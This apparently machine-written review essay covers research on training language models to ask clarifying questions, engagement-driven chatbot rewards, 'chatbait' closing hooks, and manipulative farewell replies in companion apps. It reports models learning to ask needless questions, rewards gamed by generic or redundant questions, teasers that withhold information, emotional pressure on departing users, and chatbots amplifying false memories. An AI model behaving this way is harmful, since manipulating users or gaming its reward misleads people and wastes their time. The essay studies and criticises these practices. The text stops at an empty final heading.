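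### Learning from whole conversations

A model may need to ask two questions, or may misuse the user's reply to the first, so one extra turn isn't always enough. In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) therefore let the conversation run until the model answers. Their method, Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training, starts from recorded conversations in which each assistant turn has the label "clarify" or "answer".

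1. For each turn, the recorded reply is the winner. A larger model, Gemini Ultra, writes a loser that does the opposite, such as answering where the recorded assistant asked.
2. The model in training writes its own reply. If it chooses the wrong action, its reply replaces the loser.
3. If it chooses the right action, the conversation continues, with a simulated user answering any questions, until the model gives a final answer. If that answer is close enough to the correct one, the whole exchange replaces the winner. Otherwise it replaces the loser.
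4. DPO updates the model on the new pair.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a company's total liabilities, and the table lists $909 million for 2019 and $1,305 million for 2018. A model trained only to imitate recorded conversations answered with the 2019 figure. The model trained with the new method asked which year the user meant, learned that it was 2018, and gave the right number.

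Chen and colleagues wanted a method that works with very little data, so they used 50 to 250 conversations. The table shows the results on questions about financial reports for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 50 conversations. The first score gives equal weight to ambiguous and clear requests, so a model can't do well by always answering.

| Method | Choosing whether to ask | Answers after asking |
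|---|---|---|
| Imitating recorded replies | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| DPO, preferring a larger model's replies to a smaller one's | 59.4 | 35.6 |
| New method, without simulating the rest of the conversation | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| New method in full | 82.2 | 57.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with ten examples in its prompt | 81.4 | 49.7 |

Simulating the rest of the conversation mainly improved how the model used the user's answer. It barely changed the decision to ask, where its advantage shrank to 2 or 3 points with 250 conversations.

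The other two tasks show the limits of the method. Recognizing that information is missing doesn't help much if the model can't do the task. On database requests, after 250 conversations, every form of training reached at least 99.8% accuracy in choosing whether to ask. But the new method still produced a correct query only 52% of the time, compared with 70% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it reasoned step by step.

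On questions about short passages, ordinary DPO with 250 conversations had the highest accuracy, 88.0%, but scored only 46.8 on the measure that weights clear and ambiguous requests equally. A model that never asked would get about the same results if 88% of the requests were clear. The new method scored 53.3, so it wasn't much better at spotting ambiguous requests.

When a model asks a question also depends heavily on its training labels. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that if annotators recorded a question where none was necessary, the model learns to ask it.

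#### Using the size of the reward

Sorting conversations into winners and losers discards information, since a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, keep the size of the reward. They record a set of conversations once, score each one, and train the model to imitate all of them in proportion to their scores:

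*objective = average over conversations of (reward × sum of the log-probabilities of the assistant's turns)*

A conversation with a reward of 0.9 has three times the weight of one with 0.3. A second version subtracts the average reward for the same task from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If three attempts at a task score 9, 8 and 3, their weights become 0.73, 0.41 and −1.14, so training moves the model away from the worst attempt. An earlier method, STaR-GATE, trains the model to imitate only the most successful conversations.

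Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on 500 tasks from each of six problem sets, and GPT-4o scored the conversations. The second version had the highest accuracy in 7 of 12 comparisons. On one set of science questions it reached 79.9%, compared with 69.9% for STaR-GATE and 64.0% for a method using DPO at each step.

Despite the paper's title, these results are very weak evidence about clarifying questions. The simulated user sent the same three requests every time: solve the problem, think more deeply, and give a final answer. It had no missing information to reveal. The experiments show that weighting by reward can improve a model's answers over three turns, but whether this carries over to clarifying questions remains to be tested.

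#### Crediting a single reply

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, estimate what each individual reply contributes to the rest of the conversation. For every candidate, they simulate a few possible continuations, score the resulting conversations and average the scores:

*reward for a reply = average over simulated continuations of (task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's score)*

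The task score measures the final product, for example whether a program passes its tests. The middle term penalizes long conversations by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The constant λ sets how severe the penalty is, and the penalty is capped at 1. The last term is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as how interactive the conversation was. Simulating each conversation to the end would take a lot of computation, so Wu and colleagues looked only a few turns ahead and found that two turns gave a good balance between benefit and computation.

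They include a case that closely resembles the Georgia example. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. In one reply, the model provides code that also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, neither of which the user requested. In the other, the model first asks about the user's preferences. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code, but the reward from simulated turns was higher for the questions.

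The trained model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, did better on all three test tasks than the original model, with or without a prompt telling the original to ask questions. In mathematics, the original solved 11.0% of problems, the prompted model 12.5% and the best trained version 16.5%. In programming, the original passed 9.3% of tests, the prompted model 11.0% and the best trained version 14.0%. The relative gains are large, but the model still failed most of the time.

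Wu and colleagues also tested the model with people, which is unusual in this literature. They paid 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a document with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original and 15.6% less than with the prompted one. People therefore took longer with the prompted assistant than with the original, which hadn't been told to ask questions. One participant complained that the prompted assistant "asked me the same questions over and over".

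### Rewarding the question itself

Simulating continuations for every reply takes a lot of computing. Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) use less in *SpeakRL* by grading the question directly. They started from a collection of conversations about hotels, restaurants and trains, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write about 25,000 new ones with deliberate ambiguities. For example, a user might want a table somewhere central when several restaurants fit.

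The reward has two parts. The first is for format. The model gets full credit for writing out its reasoning and then a clearly marked clarifying question, and it can get partial credit for doing only one of these. The second is a grade from Claude Sonnet 4 for the question's relevance, clarity, specificity, connection to the conversation and usefulness for the task. The training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several replies to the same conversation and training makes replies like those that score above the group's average more likely.

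Nothing in this reward measures whether the booking succeeds, but success improved anyway.

| Assistant | Tasks completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, prompted | 25.6% | 8.1 |
| The same model after imitating the conversations | 28.8% | 7.3 |
| The same model after DPO | 45.7% | 5.9 |
| The same model after SpeakRL | 46.2% | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.1% | 6.3 |

The gain over the prompted model is 20.54 points, although the paper's summary gives 20.14. DPO did almost exactly as well, and the difference is well within the margin of error. It was trained on pairs of conversations with the same goal, one that succeeded after a clarifying question and one that failed without one. Most of the benefit could therefore come from this contrast in the data rather than from the reward design.

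The test is also fairly similar to the training. Acikgoz and colleagues point out that both use the same part of the original collection. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training conversations, graded the questions and played the user in the test. The model may have learned partly to ask the kind of question that Claude Sonnet 4 readily answers.

### Asking for what matters and what the user knows

Judging a question relevant doesn't show whether the answer would change the result or whether the user can give it. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) measures both and uses the measurements to train CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model. CLARITI reads a bug report and questions the user once, then a separate coding agent tries to fix the bug.

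#### Which missing information matters

They first studied 112 vague bug reports for which experts had explained what was missing, and sorted the missing information into six types. GPT-5 then rewrote 500 other reports, some more than once, removing one or more of these types. The agent succeeded on 23.7% of 700 rewritten reports, compared with 43.8% when it had the complete reports.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues divided this loss among the types using Shapley attribution, a method from game theory that measures how much each item adds, averaged over every order in which the items could arrive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent succeeds 20% of the time with neither the error message nor the software version, 34% with only the message, 24% with only the version, and 44% with both. The message adds 14 percentage points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its share is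 17. The version adds 4 or 10, so its share is 7. The shares add up to the full gain of 24 points.

The researchers trained a model to predict success from which of six types of information were present, then applied the same idea to its predictions. The table shows the resulting weights and how GPT-5 and CLARITI later distributed their questions.

| Type of information | Weight | GPT-5's questions | CLARITI's questions |
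|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong, such as an error message | 0.340 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| How to implement the fix | 0.184 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Software version and environment | 0.163 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| How to reproduce the bug | 0.143 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| What should happen instead | 0.105 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Outside documents and links | 0.065 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

The confidence intervals overlap, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues call the ranking only indicative. They also argue that the information people most often leave out isn't the information that matters most, but the paper's figures for this are inconsistent. In the text, expected behaviour is missing from 65% of the vague reports and error information from 33%, while the table reverses these figures. If the table is right, the information most often missing is also the most important.

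#### What users can answer

In the test of answerability, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano wrote questions about 500 of the shortened reports. GPT-5 then compared each question with the short and complete versions of the report. A question was answerable if its answer appeared only in the complete report, unanswerable if the answer appeared in neither version, and redundant if the short report already contained the answer.

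Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see, copy or try. "Share the stack trace" is a good request because the user only has to paste the text the program printed when it crashed. "What is the middleware execution order?" concerns the program's internal workings, which someone reporting a bug probably doesn't know. A user can say which version of Python they have but not which would be optimal. Asking for a ten-line example is better than asking for a description of the whole system. Each of these differences was small on its own.

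Asking more questions didn't reliably help. As the number of questions rose, the success rate levelled off and the proportion of answerable questions fell.

#### Training in four stages

CLARITI first learned by imitating 3,000 examples. It then often asked about things the report already contained, or used stock questions that would suit any bug. To correct this, Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained it further with GRPO on 1,000 reports, scoring each set of questions in four stages:

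1. *Non-redundancy* is the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer.
2. *Diversity* is the share of questions that aren't too similar to others in the set or to questions about other reports.
3. *Answerability* is the share of questions that the complete report answers.
4. *Relevance* is the average weight of the questions, using the weights in the table above.

The final reward is the plain average of the four scores. A set that fails a stage gets nothing and doesn't reach the next one. The order matters because a redundant question is always easy to answer. Without the first stage, the model could be told that a program stops with exit code 1, ask which exit code it stops with, and earn full marks for answerability.

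The reward has no explicit penalty for each question, but it still favours short lists because every score is an average. A second question that is sound but less important therefore lowers the total. For example, adding a good question about the software version to a good one about the error reduces the average weight from 0.340 to about 0.25. This helps explain why CLARITI asks so few questions, but it also means the reward can discourage a useful second question.

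The results below come from 250 shortened reports.

| Questions from | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI after imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without the answerability stage | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the relevance stage | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| CLARITI in full | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

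CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions than GPT-5 and fixed three more of the 250 reported bugs. The lead in bugs fixed is small, so the main achievement is the reduction in questions. In one case, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, and CLARITI asked nothing.

Removing the answerability stage hurt performance most. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its context with useless material. The table doesn't quite support this, since the score without that stage, 24.4%, is still slightly better than the score from asking nothing. It does suggest that such questions are almost entirely a waste of the user's time.

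Even the full version of CLARITI scored only 0.373 on answerability, almost the same as GPT-5's 0.369. By this measure, most of its questions obtained no new information. It improved on GPT-5 mainly by asking about more important things, but it was worse at noticing gaps that only a good understanding of the code would reveal.

### How the training goes wrong

A model rewarded for asking questions may simply ask more of them. Wu and colleagues tested their trained model on clear and ambiguous questions that it hadn't trained on. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but it also asked for needless clarification on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. Both rates roughly tripled, so the model had learned to ask more often without becoming much better at telling when to ask.

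The judge's score for interactivity may be part of the explanation. Suppose one conversation earns 0.5 for the task, loses 0.2 for length and gets 0.4 from the judge, for a total of 0.7. Another earns only 0.4 for the task and loses 0.3 for length, but gets 0.8 from the judge because it is full of questions. Its total is 0.9, so training reinforces it more. Real engagement signals, such as whether users keep talking, could create a similar incentive.

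Instructions can cause the same problem. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask questions where appropriate, its requests for elaboration rose from 11% to 42% of turns in the emotional support conversations, above the human rate of 28%. It also asked clarifying questions more often, but their timing matched people's no better than before.

The methods differ in how they discourage needless questions.

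| Method | What counts against a needless question |
|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | It loses a tie with a direct answer |
| Chen and colleagues | It loses wherever the data label the request as clear |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | A discount for each extra step, which they propose but don't test |
| Wu and colleagues | A penalty for the length of the conversation |
| Acikgoz and colleagues | Nothing explicit |
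| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | It lowers the average score if it is redundant or unanswerable |

The tie-break does very little to deter questions, because any improvement in the answer justifies asking. The discount comes closest to subtracting the burden of asking. It multiplies the quality of the final answer by γⁿ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 and n is the number of steps. With γ = 0.9, an answer of quality 0.8 after one step scores 0.72, while an answer of quality 0.9 after three steps scores 0.66. Mukherjee and colleagues consider such a penalty critical, because each reply from the user makes success more likely and without a penalty the model could keep asking forever.

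Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that their reward could encourage long or repetitive questions. That didn't happen in their test, where conversations became shorter, but every conversation involved a booking with many details to settle. Late in training, the model's reasoning included the remark that it should "ensure everything is clear to avoid any mix-ups", which would justify a question in almost any conversation.

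A model can also earn a reward with little effort by asking generic questions. "Can you provide more details?" is relevant to nearly every request, and any user can answer it, but it doesn't specify which details would help. A grader who sees one conversation at a time may not notice that the model asks everyone the same thing. CLARITI's diversity stage addresses this by comparing questions across reports. It doesn't eliminate stock questions, since one of the paper's showcase examples still ends with a request for the relevant software versions. But a stock question can still be worth asking if the answer varies and affects the fix.

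The simulated user may be the most serious weakness. Zhang and colleagues gave theirs the correct answer, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave theirs the complete bug report. Such a user replies at once, understands the question and never gives up. This could easily change what a model should learn. The size of the problem is unknown because none of these papers measured how readily its simulated user answered compared with a person.

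In the Georgia example, the question was worth 9 because the user was certain to answer it. If 40% of users left when they saw a question instead of a list, and got nothing from the conversation, the question would be worth 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. The guess, at 5.6, would again be the better reply, but a model trained with a simulated user who always answers would not learn this.

The study with 201 people doesn't settle the matter either. Wu and colleagues paid the participants and required at least eight turns of conversation, so nobody could leave as soon as they saw a question.

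CLARITI's training probably also discourages some questions that a real user could answer in a minute, because it treats a question as unanswerable whenever the original bug report doesn't contain the answer. A person who reports a bug often knows more than they wrote down, and can run a command or take a screenshot if someone asks.

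## Questions and offers at the end of a reply

Real users, unlike simulated ones, can close the app, and some companies use this as a training signal by favouring replies that people answer. Such a signal could lead to many offers to continue, because ending with a question is an easy way to get an answer. Chai and Meta have described using it for social chatbots, but its use in general assistants such as ChatGPT is only an inference.

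### Rewarding replies that keep people talking

Chai is an app where people chat with AI characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company chose its characters' replies:

1. The chatbot writes four candidate replies.
2. A smaller model estimates how likely the user is to keep talking after each one.
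3. The app shows the user the candidate with the highest estimate.

The smaller model learned from millions of past replies. In the simplest version, a reply counted as a success if the user sent another message and a failure if they didn't, so the last reply in every conversation counted as a failure.

This may be reasonable for entertainment, but it would be perverse for an assistant. A traveller who asks for the last train to Newport, gets the right time and leaves would count as a failure. The method would also favour unnecessary questions. Suppose 60% of users respond to a plain answer and 70% to the same answer with a question added. The app would always add the question, even if users liked the longer reply no better.

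Chai tested three versions of the smaller model for 30 days, each on a separate group of new users. The table compares each version with the same chatbot without the smaller model.

| What the smaller model predicts | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

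The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the last two are hard to tell apart. But the version that lengthened conversations most had the lowest retention of the three. A company that wants loyal users therefore has some reason not to maximise conversation length.

Conversation length is a crude measure in other ways too. Irvine and colleagues found that delaying replies by one second shortened conversations by 3%. A long conversation can also be a bad sign. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that, in the logs of delusional users, conversations ran more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest.

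Meta used a similar signal for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. Meta used these predictions, along with predicted thumbs-up reactions, to select replies for the training data. The main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Seven of the eight versions Meta released between July 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement in week-long randomised tests, by up to 19.4% on Meta's measure of depth. Meta changed many things between versions, so the ten-minute signal may have contributed little.

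Neither company's results show that the reward produced more questions. Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length and retention, but didn't count questions. Nie and colleagues also distinguish the goal of social chat from that of assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which people mainly expect to be knowledgeable and helpful.

### Other ways an assistant could pick up the habit

A model could learn to make offers without being rewarded for long conversations, because raters may prefer replies that end by offering more help. The little evidence available suggests the opposite. In UltraFeedback, an AI-rated collection that Shaikh and colleagues examined, the preferred replies contained fewer questions than the rejected ones. However, that count includes both clarifying questions and offers, and raters might like offers but dislike clarifying questions.

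Models may also have learned to make polite closing offers from human text, since shop assistants and helpdesk staff routinely finish with "Is there anything else I can help with?" But imitation doesn't explain why ChatGPT's suggestions became more common from 2024.

A developer can also change the habit through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a system prompt change in January 2026 that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Adding one line about suggesting a next step could have a large effect on closing offers, although the notes don't mention such a line.

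The notes do show that OpenAI has deliberately changed how much initiative ChatGPT takes in conversations. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI announced that it had made GPT-4o "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". It said it wanted to make the model more useful. Four days later, it withdrew its latest update to the model because the replies were too agreeable. It isn't clear from the notes how OpenAI made the model more proactive or whether it counted longer conversations as a success.

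### How often people follow ChatGPT's suggestions

Karnam and colleagues collected the best data on this, the ChatGPT histories of 300 people in the United States and four European countries. Each person had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so they were fairly committed users. They requested their histories from OpenAI under European data protection law and were paid to donate them. Most of the conversations took place before the study began, so the donors weren't writing them for researchers.

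Karnam and colleagues define steering as ending a reply with a follow-up question or a request for more information. They used GPT-4o to classify whether the user had followed a suggestion, based on each reply and the user's next message.

ChatGPT made no suggestion in 57.1% of turns. When it did make one, users followed it about 43% of the time (18.3% of all turns). This measure includes clarifying questions, so it isn't the acceptance rate for continuation offers. If ChatGPT asks "Which Newport?" and the user replies "The one in Wales", that counts as successful steering, although the user is only clarifying their own request. The measure also relies on the user's next message, so it apparently leaves out people who read an offer and leave without replying.

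The labels are also fairly noisy. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 75% of a sample of 262 turns, so the true shares could differ by several points.

The share of conversations in which the user followed a suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50% after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Random labelling errors are unlikely to explain such a large increase, but the labelling model may have labelled newer replies differently because of their style. The analysis stops in October 2025, so it doesn't cover the models that people complained about in 2026.

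Conversations in which users followed a suggestion also became longer, especially after GPT-4o appeared. Karnam and colleagues conclude that successful steering encourages deeper conversations. But this is a correlation, and their way of counting conversations would create one even if steering had no effect. A conversation counts as "followed" if it contains at least one followed suggestion, and a longer conversation has more chances to contain one. If users followed a suggestion in 18.3% of turns at random, 33% of two-turn conversations would qualify, compared with 87% of ten-turn conversations.

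The same arithmetic may have inflated the rise from 11% to almost 50%, if conversations grew longer over the period. Longer conversations can't explain the whole rise, because the average share of turns in which people followed a suggestion also went up.

People followed ChatGPT's suggestions in 42% of conversations where they treated it as a companion, 34% where they used it as an assistant and 25% where they used it as an adviser. They disclosed personal data in about 60% of conversations where they followed a suggestion and about 40% of those where they passed over every suggestion. Part of that gap arises because answering a request for personal details counts as following a suggestion.

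### The dispute over "chatbait"

Critics call closing hooks "chatbait", after "clickbait". *The Atlantic* published an article about them in September 2025. Tom's Guide's *Chatbait is the new clickbait* argues that the practice makes sense for companies competing for the top ranking, and that users should ask whether AI assistants are helping them or just encouraging them to keep chatting.

The complaints grew sharper in March 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant. MediaCat UK collected examples posted on Reddit. One reply about haircuts ended by mentioning a specific mistake that stylists make with wolf cuts, without naming it. Another offered to reveal a "life changing hack" that takes three minutes. These endings are worse than ordinary offers to continue because the model could have named the mistake in the space it used to mention it.

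OpenAI responded on 16 March, less than two weeks after the release, by announcing in its notes an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "teaser-style phrasing" such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". According to Particle.news, Android Headlines reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking was getting similar changes, but OpenAI's notes mention only GPT-5.3 Instant.

With the update, OpenAI in effect admitted that the phrasing was a problem, but it didn't explain where the phrasing came from. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) lists fewer "unnecessary dead ends" among the model's improvements, which may be a clue. A model trained to avoid dead ends might learn to end every reply with a hook, though OpenAI may only have meant needless refusals.

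In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) says the model "asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions". The announcement reports a 52.5% reduction in false claims on medical, legal and financial prompts, but gives no figure for the reduction in questions. In one of its examples, a user asks for a new tea place to try, and the model works out their taste from past chats instead of asking.

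There is even less evidence for late 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes the company's announcements, records a GPT-6 update on 29 October that made replies more concise and less flattering. The update applied to Free, Go and signed-out users, while the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers stayed the same. More concise replies may well contain fewer closing offers, but the announcement doesn't mention them. There seems to be no published count of closing offers for GPT-6 or its successors, so the evidence that the habit has declined comes mostly from OpenAI's own statements.

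The dispute about motive is also unresolved. MediaCat UK argues that the hooks are meant to increase engagement. OpenAI claims 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, but the analyst Benedict Evans pointed out that 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. Such light use gives OpenAI a reason to want longer conversations, but it isn't evidence that the company trained ChatGPT to prolong them. OpenAI also has reasons not to prolong conversations this way, since every extra turn uses computing power and, according to Particle.news, some users said the hooks had made them stop using ChatGPT.

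### When an offer saves effort

Users often don't know what an assistant can do. The would-be baker may not think to ask for a month-by-month cash forecast, or may not know such a thing exists. If the assistant offers one after listing the start-up costs, the baker can get it by typing "yes".

An offer can save time even for a user who would have thought of the request anyway. If reading an offer takes two seconds and writing the same request takes thirty, the offer saves time on average when more than one user in fifteen wants it. A good guess about the next step should easily meet that threshold.

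Acceptance doesn't prove that the offer was useful, though. Saying yes takes much less effort than reading another page, so some people will accept a budget they never open. An offer can also interrupt someone who was about to raise something more important.

The more useful distinction is between offering extra work and withholding information. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of instructions for an AI judge of assistants' behaviour, lists "cliffhangers" among its engagement hooks, which include withholding information that the assistant could give at once. It also lists invitations to return that aren't tied to a concrete task. The haircut teaser is clearly a cliffhanger, but the offer of a cash forecast isn't, because the forecast would add a page that the baker may not want.

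If giving the tip takes no more words than offering it, the assistant should just give it. The assistant should also include anything, however long, that the baker needs to avoid a serious mistake, such as signing a lease before checking whether the building can have a commercial oven. An offer is best for work that is long and optional, and it should describe the work clearly enough that the user knows what they are accepting.

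This test doesn't depend on the company's motive, since a useful offer may also serve the company and an unhelpful one may come from a training accident. But a company that measures success by conversation length can't tell useful offers from unhelpful ones, because users reply to both.

### Questions after a goodbye

An offer is hardest to defend when the user has already said they are leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six companion apps respond to a goodbye. They ran 200 short conversations with each app, using GPT-4o to write the user's side, then said goodbye after four exchanges and recorded the reply.

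| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Adding Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31%. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?". A fifth pressed the user to respond, usually with questions, and 16% hinted at something the user would miss.

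Chai had the lowest rate of the five, although it was the one that had described selecting replies that keep conversations going. Its system may have changed since 2023. Still, this result is a reason not to assume that an engagement signal always produces farewell hooks, or that a hook proves there was such a signal.

De Freitas and colleagues then ran an experiment to test the causal effect of these replies. They had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Each person got one of six replies at random and could stay for up to ten more minutes.

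| Reply to the goodbye | Average further messages | Average further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role play | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complaining that the user hadn't answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 |

The paper reports that the hooks increased engagement by up to 14 times. Its average message counts show an increase of nearly 16 times, but only because people who got a friendly goodbye sent almost no messages. The teaser kept people in the conversation for an extra 82 seconds on average.

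In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the teaser raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57, so enjoyment doesn't explain why people stayed. The teaser worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. With the more forceful replies in the first experiment, anger accounted for some of the extra messages. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a hook. In 75% of them the user repeated that they were leaving, and many users were just being polite.

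The setting was artificial because participants were instructed to say goodbye and knew they could keep chatting. Someone who had to leave, for example to catch a bus, would be harder to delay. De Freitas and colleagues also chose companion apps over general assistants because the apps sell an emotional relationship, so the pleading replies may not work as well from an assistant that people use for tasks such as spreadsheets.

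The teaser probably does carry over, because it depends only on the user's curiosity. De Freitas and colleagues explain it with Loewenstein's information-gap theory, which Borah and colleagues also used to define good exploratory questions. But a teaser creates the gap by leaving out a sentence, while an exploratory question draws attention to a gap already in the user's thinking.

Market pressure may do little to discourage teasers. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The teaser scored 43 out of 100, about the same as a neutral goodbye at 46, while the reply that described grabbing the user's arm scored 74. The teaser had also held people longest of the hooks, yet it seemed to put them off least. The complaints about ChatGPT suggest that people lose patience with teasers when they see them every day.

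### What the law restricts

The first American laws on companion chatbots mostly require reminders. New York's law, in force since November 2025, makes companies tell users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, makes companies remind users they know are minors every three hours to take a break. An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use, but legislators removed that part.

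Washington State's House Bill 2225, from 2026, covers behavior closer to what the farewell study examined. It targets manipulative ways of keeping minors engaged, such as an AI companion that acts lonely or abandoned when a child tries to end the conversation. Such a rule is harder to apply to a teaser with no emotional appeal, although that was the most effective hook in the experiment. None of these measures is aimed at an ordinary offer to turn a list of costs into a budget.

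## How a question can commit the user to a frame

A closing question can hold a user's attention for another minute or two, but the answer may have a longer effect because it can commit the user to a frame. A frame is a description of the situation that the user and assistant take for granted. The assistant can introduce one without arguing for it, by asking a question that makes sense if the frame is right.

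### The mechanism, step by step

Suppose a user is thinking of quitting their job to open a bakery, and the assistant asks, "When will you hand in your notice?"

1. *The question carries a presupposition.* "When" takes for granted that the user will resign.
2. *A direct answer accepts it.* "In March" does so, and so does "not before March".
3. *The answer supplies details in the user's own words.* The user writes, "Probably March, after my bonus." The assistant mentioned neither March nor a bonus, so the plan now looks like the user's own.
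4. *Later turns build on the answer.* The assistant draws up a timeline that ends in March and asks whether the lease should start before or after. Staying in the job would now mean abandoning a plan.

The user's answer can also commit the assistant to the frame. A language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, so "March" can shape its later replies even if the user typed it without much thought.

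The philosopher David Lewis described the first two steps in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). He compared a conversation to a baseball game, with a "score" that includes whatever the speakers currently presuppose. A batter who walks to first base after three balls instead of the required four has made a mistake, but the score of a conversation can change to make a remark acceptable. If the remark needs a presupposition, that presupposition joins the score as soon as someone makes the remark, provided nobody objects. Lewis called this accommodation. It is usually helpful, since a person who says "I have to collect my sister" shouldn't have to establish first that they have one.

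Lewis's rule covers what a conversation treats as settled, which may differ from what the speakers believe. The would-be baker might say "March" only to see what a timeline would look like. Experiments can test whether going along with a question changes what people think.

### Question wording and memory

The best-known experiments are about eyewitnesses. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. Students who read that the cars "smashed into" each other estimated 40.8 miles per hour on average, and those who read "contacted" estimated 31.8. In a second experiment, with 150 students, Loftus and Palmer asked a week later whether there had been any broken glass. There had been none, but 16 of the 50 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of 50 in a "hit" group and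 6 of 50 who had not been asked about speed.

"Smashed" is more a loaded word than a presupposition. Loftus's *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (1975) tested a presupposition directly. Students watched a film, and some were asked how fast a car was going when it passed "the barn", although the film showed no barn. A week later, 17.3% of them reported seeing a barn, compared with 2.7% of students whose question hadn't mentioned one. Many later experiments have confirmed that misleading questions can distort what people report, although most people in these two studies resisted the suggestion.

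A chatbot can make the distortion worse. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), 200 people watched a video of a crime and then answered questions, five of them misleading. A chatbot that agreed with people's answers and reinforced them produced 1.7 times as many false memories as a written survey and more than three times as many as a control condition. The survey contained the same misleading questions, so much of the chatbot's extra effect probably came from what it said after each answer.

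All of this concerns details of a short film that people saw once. Someone's plans or view of their marriage may be much harder to shift, because the person has far more to check a suggestion against.

### Do people stick to what they have said?

The third and fourth steps depend on a different idea, that people try to stay consistent with what they have already said or done. In Freedman and Fraser's *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), 76% of householders who had agreed to display a small road-safety sign later agreed to a large, ugly one in their front garden, compared with 17% of those who had received no earlier request.

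Beaman and colleagues (1983) later combined fifteen years of such experiments and found a small average effect, much smaller than in earlier work. Nearly half of the studies had found no effect or an effect in the opposite direction.

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 4,898 people in 39 laboratories wrote an essay, either on a neutral topic or in favour of a policy they opposed. People who had argued for the policy ended up more favourable to it than people who had written the neutral essay, whether or not they had felt free to refuse. Classic dissonance theory predicts a larger change in people who felt free to refuse, because they have to justify the essay to themselves, but the experiment didn't find this difference.

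Putting a position into their own words can change people's attitudes, for reasons that remain unclear. A typical reply to a chatbot, such as "probably March, after my bonus", is far shorter than an essay and presumably has much less effect. But a long conversation might contain dozens of such replies, and nobody knows whether their effects add up.

### The newscaster example

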